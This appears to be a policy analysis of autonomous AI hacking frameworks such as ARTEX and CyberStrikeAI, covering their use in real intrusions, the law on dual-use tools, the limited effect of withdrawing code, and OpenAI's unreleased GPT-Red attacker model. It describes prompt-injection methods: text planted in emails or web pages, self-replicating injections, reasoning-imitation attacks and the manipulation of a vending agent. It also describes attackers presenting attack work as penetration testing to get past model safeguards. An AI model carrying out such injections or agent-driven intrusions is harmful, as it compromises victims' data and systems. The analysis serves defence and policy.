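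CrowdStrike had not seen Vapor Panda use AI tools before, and the group's list of targets grew once it had ARTEX. This is close to the before-and-after comparison described above, so it is reasonable evidence that ARTEX helped the group expand its targeting. It isn't conclusive, because the group's superiors could have ordered a bigger campaign at the same time, or the group could have expanded with another tool.

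People still did some of the important work. Recovered transcripts show an operator giving the agents instructions in Chinese at decision points. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a 2022 export from that body's mail server, which a newcomer who downloaded ARTEX would not have had. The export contained keys that the body had probably never replaced.

One of the FBI's stronger claims is that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. That may well be true, but Vapor Panda was already an established group, so its campaign shows what ARTEX does for experienced people and is little evidence of what it does for beginners.

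### Attacks with CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI was the better-known project on GitHub. It had more than 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks before its owner, the Chinese security company ThreatBook, discontinued it in November 2026, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

The Russian security company Kaspersky investigated attackers who used it against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. According to Zorz, the attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then went quiet for two weeks. Once they installed the agent, it secured its foothold and surveyed the machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it spread to other machines, collected passwords and exported a database in less than an hour. The attackers controlled administrator accounts for the whole network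 three to four days after installing the agent.

The agent played no part in the initial break-in, and attackers who were already inside could have continued by hand or with an older tool. CyberStrikeAI probably saved them time, but how much is hard to say because the humans and the agent did different jobs and nobody has explained the two-week pause.

Microsoft has linked CyberStrikeAI to an attack on an internet provider. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the intruders reached subscriber records and planted remote-control scripts on three servers within 13 minutes.

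An agent's speed can give attackers uplift even if a skilled person could have done everything the agent did. A security team that needs an hour to react might stop a slow intruder but not a fast one. The FBI now advises organisations to automate their first responses, such as cancelling stolen credentials, and have staff review them afterwards.

Google's threat researchers think these agents trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). That attack used a system called exploit_agent. The FBI likewise describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy enough to trigger alerts, but warns that the attackers may finish before defenders can coordinate a response. In 2019, one argument for publishing attack tools was that they were noisy, but this argument seems weaker when the whole attack takes minutes.

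### The Italian and Swiss warnings

Italy's and Switzerland's cybersecurity agencies issued warnings in late November. The Hacker News lists the tools involved as ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, CAIRN, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness. The Italian agency had observed AI agents combining minor flaws into serious attacks, adapting their approach and writing malicious code during the attack. It thinks even attackers "with little structure" can now achieve results that used to require skilled staff. This matches the FBI's view about beginners. Both are official judgements without a published comparison to support them.

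The Swiss agency published counts, which changed a lot within eight days. They cover attacks in which an AI agent assisted, whatever the tool.

| Date in 2026 | Attacks reported | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | First cases, across at least two sectors | All known cases |
| 26 November | Five | Four |
| 2 December | Ten, across four sectors | Three |

The first row comes from the NCSC's own notice, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. The second count comes from The News International's *Switzerland reports five cyberattacks involving AI agents* (2026). That count included three operators of critical infrastructure, and the affected sectors included electricity, water and telecoms. The latest count comes from Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026), which adds that the attackers took data on about 8,000 users of a Swiss university.

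The share of successful attacks fell from 100% to 30%. A likely reason is that victims notice and report successful attacks first, and that organisations started looking for failed ones after the warning. The number of successes also fell, from four to three, presumably because somebody corrected a case or changed the definition. Early reports of AI-run attacks probably also overstate how effective the tools are, because successful attacks are noticed and reported first.

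### How investigators recognise a tool

An attack by an AI agent looks different from one by a person. The agent makes decisions faster, quickly modifies requests that fail and tries new credentials as soon as it finds them. These signs, from the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), don't reveal which agent is responsible. (The FBI writes "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order, as Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains.)

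To recognise ARTEX, the FBI suggests looking for "artex" in file names and in the label a program uses to identify itself to a website. This label is easy to change, and the FBI warns that attackers may fake it. Investigators also learn a lot from attackers' servers when they can get into them.

Both methods catch careless attackers more often than careful ones. Someone who renames their copy of ARTEX may appear in the statistics only as a user of an unknown AI agent, so the true number of ARTEX attacks could be well above the reported number. The FBI now calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards automated attacks.

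### One skilled attacker and three companies

Between 4 and 9 October 2026, one attacker broke into a US logistics company, a US insurer and a multinational insurer. All three used Apereo CAS, open-source software that lets staff sign in once for many services, and the attacker probably exploited the same flaw each time. CyberScoop's *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (2026) describes CrowdStrike's investigation.

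The AI agents worked in intense bursts. After a burst, the attacker paused to improve the method, then launched a more effective attack minutes later. The attacker also fixed tools that failed and used stolen data to plan the next steps. By the third break-in, the attacker needed only one 74-minute session to work out how the company encrypted its credentials, move deeper into the network and take passwords and certificate keys.

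Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike worries more about this combination of human and machine than about an attacker who simply picks a target and presses start, because a skilled person adds information. The FBI and the Italian agency focus more on unskilled attackers. Both skilled and unskilled attackers could benefit, but most of the detailed cases so far involve capable people who gained speed and reach. If that pattern holds, a developer who asks only whether a tool would turn beginners into hackers will underestimate the harm.

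Meyers also says that AI is largely "just doing what we already know", and that organisations could usually have fixed the weaknesses beforehand. CrowdStrike doesn't name the attacker's framework in its account, so it is unclear from this case how much any one published tool contributed.

### Would another tool have served?

Attackers have plenty of alternatives. Meyers counts dozens of free or cheap offensive frameworks on the open internet. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an espionage group that used Hermes, an open-source AI agent that the operator had set up to act as an expert in offensive security. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used a system of 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries.

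Some attackers were using AI tools before ARTEX existed. In November 2025, eight months before ARTEX was released, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool against roughly thirty organisations. Oathout and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

This evidence suggests that withholding any one framework would have prevented only some of the attacks made with it. Frameworks may still matter, because Anthropic expects the most dangerous attackers to stand out for their scaffolding, the code around a model that lets it carry an attack from one stage to the next. The group in the 2025 campaign used about as many techniques as attackers Anthropic considers a medium risk, but Anthropic gave it the maximum risk score because of how it had organised the AI agent's work.

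The consulting firm Booz Allen has tested this more directly, in an experiment on nine American and nine Chinese models described in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* (Constantin, 2026). Each model had its own attacking machine and issued commands one at a time, with no supporting software and no human help. Half of the test measured whether a model could find flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code. The other half measured how far it got in an attack on a defended company network, from first access to full administrator control. Booz Allen scored the attacks from network records and security logs, so false claims of success did not raise a model's score.

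Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80 and was the only model to complete the attack. When it started with a stolen employee password, it took administrator control on every attempt. It also succeeded without any password, which no other model did. Booz Allen had withheld supporting software, called an attack harness, from all 18 models. When it then gave an inexpensive harness to the model ranked 15th, that model matched Claude Mythos.

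This is the best evidence that the tool itself matters, because the same model did far better with added software than without it. It is limited as evidence about publication, because one model's improvement doesn't show that every weak model would gain as much, and Booz Allen did not compare its harness with ARTEX or with what a criminal could build alone.

The low cost of the harness also supports arguments both for and against withholding frameworks. Frameworks seem to give attackers a lot of help, which is a reason to withhold them. But if a good one is cheap to build, attackers can replace any that a developer withholds. The first good framework probably helped attackers much more than the thirtieth will, so each developer can argue that releasing one more makes no difference, an argument that Shevlane and Dafoe reject.

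### Language models as a second point of control

ARTEX includes no language model, so users must connect one. A model's provider can therefore, in principle, stop a framework like this from working by refusing to help with attacks, even after the code is public. The FBI lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models that ARTEX can use. Investigators have mostly found DeepSeek's Flash models on the attackers' systems they have analysed. The FBI attributes this to the models' abilities, their low cost and a lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as penetration testing.

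In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. Another AI model judged the answers and counted a violation when an answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did worst, with violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%.

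These figures don't translate directly into attacks prevented. Scale used single prompts, while a framework sends a model a long series of requests, many of which look harmless on their own. Oathout and colleagues point out that a refusal can also hurt a defender who asks for the same help.

The larger problem is that attackers can choose their model, and no company can suspend them if they run it themselves. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker in the Apereo case used a customised version of GLM, an open-weight Chinese model. If Booz Allen's result extends to open-weight models, the problem is worse, because a good framework would make up for much of what attackers lose by avoiding the strictest companies.

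### Selling a tool does not keep it from criminals

Commercial licensing has not prevented misuse of Cobalt Strike, a tool created in 2012 to imitate how intruders operate inside a network and now sold by the security company Fortra. Ransomware gangs and state-backed hackers, including Russian and Chinese ones, have long used pirated copies, according to Martin (2026), in *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after 'AI-driven' security incident*.

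The price and the checks on buyers may still have kept some people out, but nobody knows how many more criminals would have used a free version. Enforcement also seems to have helped. In 2024 police forces from several countries acted against hundreds of unlicensed installations, and Fortra, the seller, says this contributed to an 80% drop in malicious use. That figure is the company's own, and the drop would include attackers who switched to another program and did just as much harm.

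On 30 November 2026 Fortra detected a breach of its systems. It took its download server offline, revoked every licence key and prepared a new version that does the same things but rejects the old keys. Fortra called the breach "AI-driven" but did not explain what AI had done, how the attackers got in or whether they had taken any licensing material. It said it had no evidence they had obtained customer information, and did not believe anyone had tampered with downloads.

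Fortra's revocation of the old keys should stop anyone from installing the software with a stolen one. Existing copies, however, keep working with their old keys until their owners install the new version, as Cimpanu (2026) notes in *Risky Bulletin*. A pirated copy that already bypasses the licence check will presumably keep working too. The revocation caused the most trouble for paying customers, who had to wait for new keys and downloads.

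### AI-testing tools

The attacks with ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI were on ordinary networks, so they can't show whether criminals use garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo. Trend Micro's article on the misuse of red-team tools, *From Defense to Offense* by Hilt and Zahravi, doesn't settle the question either, because it gives no example involving an AI-testing tool. Hilt and Zahravi used AI to sort through thousands of GitHub projects and then reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. They describe attackers who run published tools unchanged, disguise them or build their own from them. Their example of state use is the hacking group APT41, which adopted GC2, a tool that hides its communications in Google Sheets and Google Drive.

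A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that these tools are harmless, because criminals may so far gain less from a jailbreak than from a network break-in. That could change as companies give AI agents more access, and the FBI already warned in its December notice of prompt injection through emails, invoices and customer tickets.

Misuse would also be hard to detect. An attacker could run thousands of prompts against a private copy of a model and use only the one that worked. The victim would see a single malicious email that doesn't identify the program that found the wording. ARTEX is much easier to notice because it has to run against the victim's own systems.

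Attackers may not need the tools, because they can write prompts by hand. Scale's results offer some support for this, since human-written prompts succeeded 44% of the time against the most permissive model. They succeeded less than 1% of the time against the two most resistant models, where an automated search could save an attacker a lot of work. The tools therefore probably help attackers only a little against weakly protected models and more against well-protected ones.

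Companies that host AI products could help measure misuse of garak. Because the tool's standard probes are public, a company can search its logs for them and see how often they come from accounts that later do something harmful. This search would miss attackers who practise on their own machines, and the company would have to separate criminals from the many legitimate testers who send the same prompts.

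## What law and hosting platforms allow, and what withdrawal achieves

Builders of adversarial testing tools rarely need permission to publish them. Export rules mostly exempt published code, criminal liability mostly depends on the builder's intent, and GitHub, which hosts most of these tools, has long allowed them with few conditions. A builder can later take the official copy down, as the owners of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI did in autumn 2026, but by then other people had copies of both tools.

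### Export controls and published code

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries to control exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods. It isn't a binding treaty, so each member has to put the agreed lists into its own law. In December 2013 the members added controls on "intrusion software", largely because companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

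To count as intrusion software, a program must be specially designed or modified to evade monitoring tools such as antivirus software, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or change data, or alter another program's normal execution so that outside instructions can run. The members controlled the systems and programs that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. The controls therefore cover the console from which an operator directs spyware, but not the spyware on a victim's phone.

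Security researchers objected that the Wassenaar control on technology could cover an email explaining a newly found flaw to a colleague abroad. The US Commerce Department proposed a strict version in 2015 and dropped it after heavy criticism. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The rule the US adopted in 2021 has a broad exception for cybersecurity work.

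EU Regulation 2021/821 brings the Wassenaar list into European law and treats sending software abroad electronically as an export. It also lets authorities require a licence for unlisted surveillance products if the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

The Wassenaar list and the EU's version of it exempt software "in the public domain", which here means software available without restrictions on sharing it further. Copyright alone does not count as a restriction, so open-source tools should qualify. US rules similarly exempt published software.

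As a result, a company may need a licence to sell a penetration testing tool to one carefully checked customer abroad, but not to give the tool to everyone on the internet. There are good reasons for the exemption. A licence can't keep code from a foreign buyer who can download it, and requiring permission before publishing would burden science and free speech. But the exemption covers the kind of tool with the clearest record of misuse, and it makes open release legally easier than vetted access, even though vetted access is more cautious. China, where ThreatBook is based, is not a Wassenaar member and has its own export rules.

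AI-testing tools fit the 2013 definition poorly. The list's examples of protective countermeasures include sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed area of the machine, and techniques that stop code from running in the wrong part of memory. Training a model to refuse certain requests is quite different. A jailbreak also doesn't change how the model's software runs, and a prompt is text rather than a program. So garak probably falls outside the definition even without the exemption for published code.

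A trained attacker model that gets AI agents to send out private files comes closer to meeting the definition, because extracting data is one of the listed effects. If its builder licensed it privately to a few foreign companies, regulators would have to decide whether text that misleads an agent counts as software that defeats a countermeasure.

### Laws against hacking tools

Criminal law can apply even when no code crosses a border. The main international text is the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention). Article 6 calls for members to criminalise producing, selling, distributing or possessing certain tools. Germany has a corresponding offence in section 202c of its Criminal Code, and the UK has one in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

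| Law | What kind of tool | What the person must intend or believe |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | One designed or adapted mainly for offences such as illegal access | That someone will use it for such an offence |
| Germany, section 202c | A program whose purpose is such an offence | The person must be preparing an offence |
| UK, section 3A | Any article, including a program or data | That someone will use it for an offence; for a supplier, believing this is likely is enough |

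Article 6's drafters considered covering only tools with no use except crime, but thought this would make prosecution too difficult. They also rejected covering every tool a criminal could use. The article expressly excludes tools meant for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system. Members may opt out of much of the article.

When Germany passed section 202c in 2007, security professionals feared that they could go to prison for owning ordinary tools. The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed their complaints in 2009, reasoning that the section does not cover dual-use programs. Under this reading, the section covers a program suitable for crime only if its developer built or changed it for that purpose and the purpose is visible from the outside, for example in the program's design or how the developer advertises it.

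The UK offence is broader because the word "believing" could cover a developer who publishes a tool for good reasons but knows that some of the people who download it are criminals. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether the tool has wide legitimate use and how much thought the supplier gave to who would get it. It contrasts circulating a tool to a closed, vetted list of security professionals with posting it openly. British developers therefore have a legal reason to prefer vetted access, even though export rules are less strict for open release.

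A distributor's beliefs can also change over time. ARTEX's author, Autumn-27, described it as a tool for learning, research and authorised testing, which is evidence of innocent intent. Someone who started sharing a copy after the FBI's alert in November would find it harder to deny knowing how attackers use it. It is still unclear how the UK test applies to a file that thousands of strangers download, since the supplier has no particular recipient in mind.

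Chinese law may matter more for ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. China's 2021 rules on product vulnerabilities forbid publishing programs made specifically to exploit flaws in ways that endanger network security. They also require anyone who publishes details of a flaw to publish a fix or precautions at the same time. It is unclear whether these rules influenced either withdrawal.

The criminal laws cover only some uses of AI-testing tools, because they depend on offences such as unauthorised access and interference with data. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account is allowed to use it, so they may commit none of those offences even though they break the provider's terms. A tool that only finds jailbreaks could therefore be legal to distribute, even if people use it to get dangerous instructions. Prompt injection is more likely to be covered, because planting text that makes a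 stranger's AI assistant hand over their mail looks a lot like unauthorised access. The UK's wording covers data as well as programs, so it would include a plain list of prompts.

### GitHub's rules

In March 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's Exchange mail server while criminals were exploiting the same flaws. Some researchers accused GitHub of protecting its parent company. After asking for public comments, GitHub rewrote its policy that June.

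GitHub's 2021 policy explicitly permits dual-use security tools and research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. It prohibits using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks, for example as a server that delivers malware to victims. If attackers abuse a dual-use project very widely in this way, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring visitors to sign in. GitHub removes the project only as a last resort. The owner can appeal. GitHub also asks owners to describe potentially harmful content clearly and to list a contact for abuse reports.

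This policy has little effect on a tool like ARTEX. An attacker needs GitHub only once, to download the code, and then runs the program on their own server. GitHub was still hosting an English translation of ARTEX 11 days after the FBI published its alert.

The policy also fits jailbreaks poorly because it addresses technical harms such as downtime and data loss. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write instructions for a weapon causes neither, so GitHub would have to rely on its other rules about harmful content.

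Material can disappear from a hosting platform even when the platform's policy is permissive. The archive of vx-underground, a large public collection of malware samples, source code and papers, disappeared from GitHub in October 2026. It is harder to justify than a testing tool because much of it is malware that criminals wrote to do damage, although defenders study it to learn how to detect new variants. Researchers who depend on such a collection should probably keep their own copy.

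### The removal of ARTEX

Autumn-27 published ARTEX on 26 July 2026 and took it off GitHub on 8 October, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). In a statement quoted in Cox's *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (2026), Autumn-27 denied any link to the attacks, called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent", and said ARTEX would become closed source and receive no more updates. GitHub shows the same "not found" page for deleted and private projects, so outsiders cannot tell whether Autumn-27 still has the code there.

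Removing a project from GitHub does not remove its forks. Autumn-27 also had little legal power over them, because ARTEX carried the AGPL licence. The permission this licence grants is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms, which include offering the source code of any modified version they distribute. In late November several people were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub. *I’m not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026) describes asking them about requests to take it down, and its title suggests that at least one of them refused.

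ARTEX was also available from other sources. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists translated versions, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. YAC News reports that the security company ReversingLabs examined 184 builds and sorted them into 11 families of forks, some renamed and some disguised behind harmless-looking page titles.

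The security firm Intezer made the most detailed count of ARTEX's spread, reported in The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). People control ARTEX through a web page, or console, on their own server. Every version shows the same small icon in the browser tab, including the translation and the renamed forks that Intezer checked. Researchers looked for this icon in scans of the public internet from 1 June to 24 November and found it at 8,427 addresses, 7,596 (90%) of which first appeared after the removal.

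Fewer than 10 new consoles a week appeared in August. After the removal, between 900 and 1,300 appeared each week, and about 4,200 were online during the final week of the data.

The English translation appeared on GitHub the day the original disappeared. By 24 November it had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), roughly ten times the original's 1,500 to 2,000 stars. On 20 November someone forked it about every two minutes, which would account for a tenth of its forks if that rate held all day.

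But the translation probably doesn't explain most of the spread. Among consoles with a readable title, 80% were in Chinese, 19% in English and about 1% in Korean. If the same shares apply to all 8,427 consoles, about 1,600 were in English. Even if all of those appeared after the removal, about 6,000 others did too. Most people who set up ARTEX after 8 October therefore seem to have found a copy in Chinese without much trouble.

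The internet-scanning company Censys found far fewer consoles than Intezer, with 1,465 exposed machines in early November (Lake, 2026, *ARTEX*). The two counts are compatible because Censys presumably counted machines online at around the same time, whereas Intezer added up every address over nearly six months, and half of its consoles were reachable for eight days or less. The FBI's figure of more than 1,600 is probably not independent of Censys's, since the FBI alert draws on Censys's research (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

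### Did the removal make any difference?

The count shows that the removal failed to stop ARTEX from spreading. The Hacker News goes further, writing that the removal was supposed to slow ARTEX down and that "the opposite happened". But the count doesn't show that the removal caused the increase, or even that ARTEX spread faster than it would have if Autumn-27 had done nothing.

One reason is that the number of consoles was already growing quickly. There were 831 by the time of the removal, and at most about 45 of them could have appeared in August. Nearly 800 must therefore have appeared between 1 September and 8 October, an average of about 150 a week.

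If 10 new consoles appeared in the last week of August and the weekly number then rose by a constant factor, it would have had to slightly more than double every week for the total to reach nearly 800 in five weeks. About 430 of those consoles would have appeared in the last week before the removal. One more week at that pace gives about 900, the bottom of the range that Intezer found afterwards. The real weekly figures may have been different, but this growth alone could explain the jump to 900.

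The weekly number then stopped doubling and stayed between 900 and 1,300 for nearly seven weeks. The removal may have slowed ARTEX somewhat, or perhaps most people who wanted it soon had it.

Publicity is another possible cause of the growth after 8 October. Security companies and newspapers were reporting attacks with ARTEX throughout these weeks, and the busy day for the English translation came a week after the FBI's alert. Demand for such tools also seems to have been rising generally. The Hacker News reported at the end of November that, according to the Swiss cybersecurity agency, the number of AI agents accessible over the internet had "almost doubled" since October. A fairer test would compare ARTEX's weekly growth with that of similar frameworks whose developers left them up. If those grew just as quickly, the removal probably made little difference either way.

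The number of consoles is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. Intezer counted addresses, so an operator who moved to a new server counts twice. Many consoles belonged to researchers and professional red teams, who had more reason to install ARTEX once it became notorious. But the count misses consoles behind firewalls, and the FBI thinks the true total is probably much higher. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed copies known in early November were in use alongside other malicious tools. That gives only a rough idea of the criminal share, because legitimate testers keep attack tools on their servers too.

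Police have had more success against booters, websites that sell attacks that flood a victim with traffic. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* describes two waves of seizures. Over half of the sites seized in December 2022 returned, typically after about 20 hours, as did all of those seized in May 2023, after a median of 40 hours. But the sites' "speed did not translate into success", even though many of the new sites looked nearly identical to the old ones.

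The difference is probably that a booter is a hosted service. Customers can't launch attacks from the site while it is down, and when it returns they have to find the new address and trust that the same people run it. A takedown can therefore hurt the operator even if the site is back the next day. Someone who has already downloaded ARTEX needs Autumn-27 only for updates, so taking down published code mainly affects people who don't have it yet, and only if they can't find another copy.

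Earlier removal might have achieved more, because people are less likely to copy and translate a program that few have heard of. At the end of August there were fewer than 50 exposed consoles and much less publicity, although the FBI dates malicious use to that month or earlier. Even then, removal would not have reliably recalled ARTEX, since a single surviving copy is enough to start a fork.

### CyberStrikeAI's closed replacement

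ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI towards the end of September 2026 and discontinued the open-source version on 26 November. The company said it did so because attackers worldwide were increasingly using AI-driven penetration testing tools, including its own. It removed the project from GitHub and replaced it with a closed edition that has more features and is available only to verified enterprises. Attackers had used the open-source version despite instructions on the project's page to use it only on systems they owned or had permission to test.

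As with ARTEX, independent forks stayed online, including at least one that The Hacker News found on GitHub. Fork users lose only ThreatBook's future improvements and can still connect their copies to newer language models.

ThreatBook also had a commercial reason to withdraw the free version, which competed with the edition it now sells. That doesn't make its safety concerns insincere, but ThreatBook gave up less than a developer with nothing to sell would have. The withdrawal also hurts small organisations that used the free version for legitimate testing and can't afford the new one or can't pass the checks. They can keep using their old copy without support, switch to another free tool, or download a fork from someone they don't know.

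### Unsafe copies

ThreatBook warned users to question the safety of any forks. It has an interest in discouraging forks, but what happened with ARTEX suggests the warning is sound. YAC News describes a ready-to-run ARTEX package on Docker Hub, a public software registry, that contained a hidden backdoor outsiders could use to take over the user's machine. The package had about 9,000 downloads, though that figure may include repeated and automated ones.

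Between 2 and 4 November, 62 ARTEX installations visible on the internet were running the tampered version, about 4% of those Censys found at around the same time. In a research note on the case, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found no public report of anyone using the backdoor.

Anyone can upload a tampered copy of open-source code at any time, but withdrawing the original leaves users with no official version to download or compare with, so more of them will end up with copies from strangers. A legitimate tester who runs a tampered copy may expose clients' passwords and a list of the weaknesses in their networks. Criminals run the same risk, which may deter a few of them. But if a second criminal takes over the first one's console, the victims are probably worse off.

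ARTEX also has its own security flaws. Two teams showed that a system under attack by ARTEX can run code inside the part of the tool that holds credentials (The Hacker News, *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked*, 2026). Some defenders might want to use this against an attacker, but breaking into an attacker's server can be illegal. Testers are also at risk, because a hostile machine on a client's network could take over their copy of the tool. Autumn-27 has promised no further updates, so users of public copies have to rely on fork maintainers to fix the problem.

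A developer who withdraws a tool could reduce some of these dangers by continuing to publish security warnings and by providing a digital fingerprint of the last genuine version. Users could check their copy against the fingerprint to see whether anyone had tampered with it, but criminals could do the same and more easily avoid a backdoor.

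## Keeping a tool in-house or limiting it to vetted users

A builder who never publishes a tool has no public copies to track down later. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an AI model that attacks other AI models, but did not release it. Some companies instead let selected outsiders use software that they consider too dangerous to release to everyone. Both approaches keep the software under the builder's control, but they also exclude some people who would have used it for defence.

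### How GPT-Red learned to attack

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned by playing against defender models. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Each round of training started with an ordinary task for a defender, such as fixing code, and one place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as an email or a web page. GPT-Red received a goal, such as making the defender send out private data, and tried drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. It earned a reward if that attack worked and changed only what a real attacker could change. The defender earned a reward for resisting and finishing its task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones.

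In the accompanying paper, also called *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that an attacker trained against one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they trained theirs against many. The training run used about as much computing power as the equivalent stage of training for OpenAI's recent commercial models.

OpenAI then reran a 2025 contest in indirect prompt injection. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. Some of that gap comes from GPT-Red's chance to practise on the defender rather than from its special training. The ordinary GPT-5.5 matched the humans when it had one attempt, and did much better when it could practise too. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

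OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. Against the GPT-5.6 Sol version, 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed. Other tests found higher success rates, including one reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | How often it fails |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's attempts in the rerun contest | Under 4% |
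| Text that imitates the model's own reasoning | Under 10% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% |
| Attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI left out of training | From 11% to just under 50%, depending on the set |

The 0.05% is therefore weak evidence about indirect injection, where someone other than the user plants the text, or about attacks unlike those in training. However, Wallace and colleagues ran the contest without the extra safeguards of a real product, so a real attacker would probably do worse than GPT-Red did.

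GPT-Red has also successfully attacked Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were still being tested in July.

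### What OpenAI published instead

OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from its public models so that the attack skills stay "out of the hands of adversarial actors". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) states that GPT-Red is not a product and that OpenAI won't release it.

OpenAI published GPT-Red's training method, many results and a selection of attacks, including eight random examples with responses from an older model and GPT-5.6. Readers can learn a lot from this material but can't run GPT-Red. Some academic researchers make a similar split between methods and working attacks.

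OpenAI has since published at least one of GPT-Red's discoveries. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes the company's 25 September disclosure of injections that spread like a computer worm. In simulations, agents copied the hidden instructions into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against this behaviour. Outside commentators advised companies to limit which agents can write or send anything, which companies can do without GPT-Red.

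### Testing the argument for withholding

OpenAI's brief stated reason justifies keeping GPT-Red from everyone only if the model works on other companies' systems, those companies could not fix them all in time, and outsiders could not soon build an equally capable model.

Published evidence on other companies' systems is limited because, apart from Vendy, the tests mostly used GPT-Red against OpenAI's own models. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early version had found against one defender and replayed them against eight others, where they did not always work. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who had GPT-Red could use it to refine attacks against each new target. Many companies also build products on older OpenAI models, and GPT-Red can break nearly all of those up to GPT-5.5. A criminal with a copy would probably find plenty of targets.

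Those targets would be slow to fix. OpenAI had to train a new model to get the improvements in the table, and GPT-5.6 still fails some of the time. A company whose assistant runs on GPT-5.5 would need to switch models or add its own safeguards. Makers can patch ordinary software completely, but three security organisations still warn in a joint report that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, according to CyberScoop. However, the GPT-5.6 results also show that a developer with GPT-Red can fix a good deal, which is a reason to give other developers early access to GPT-Red rather than withhold it from them.

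Outsiders' ability to build an equivalent tool depends on their resources. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that training such an attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do", according to The Next Web. The computing cost alone probably rules out most criminal groups. A rival AI company or a well-funded state could afford it, and OpenAI has published the general method.

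The ordinary GPT-5.5 is already available as a weaker substitute for GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues gave it the same supporting software and tested it on ten data-theft tasks. It did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy tasks, then stalled on the harder ones. An attacker could do some of GPT-Red's work with a public model, but would still have to get the model to cooperate. Outsiders have also matched one of GPT-Red's best discoveries, an attack that imitates a model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found it independently at around the same time as OpenAI.

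Withholding GPT-Red probably does keep a real advantage from ordinary criminals, for a period that nobody can estimate well. The harder it is to copy, the more protection withholding gives, but the more it also hurts other developers, who can't copy it either.

### What withholding costs

Large AI companies can train their own attackers with the help of OpenAI's paper. A small company that makes an email assistant probably can't, and its customers face the same hidden instructions as OpenAI's customers. Being harder to attack is a selling point for OpenAI, so little of the harm from withholding the tool falls on OpenAI itself.

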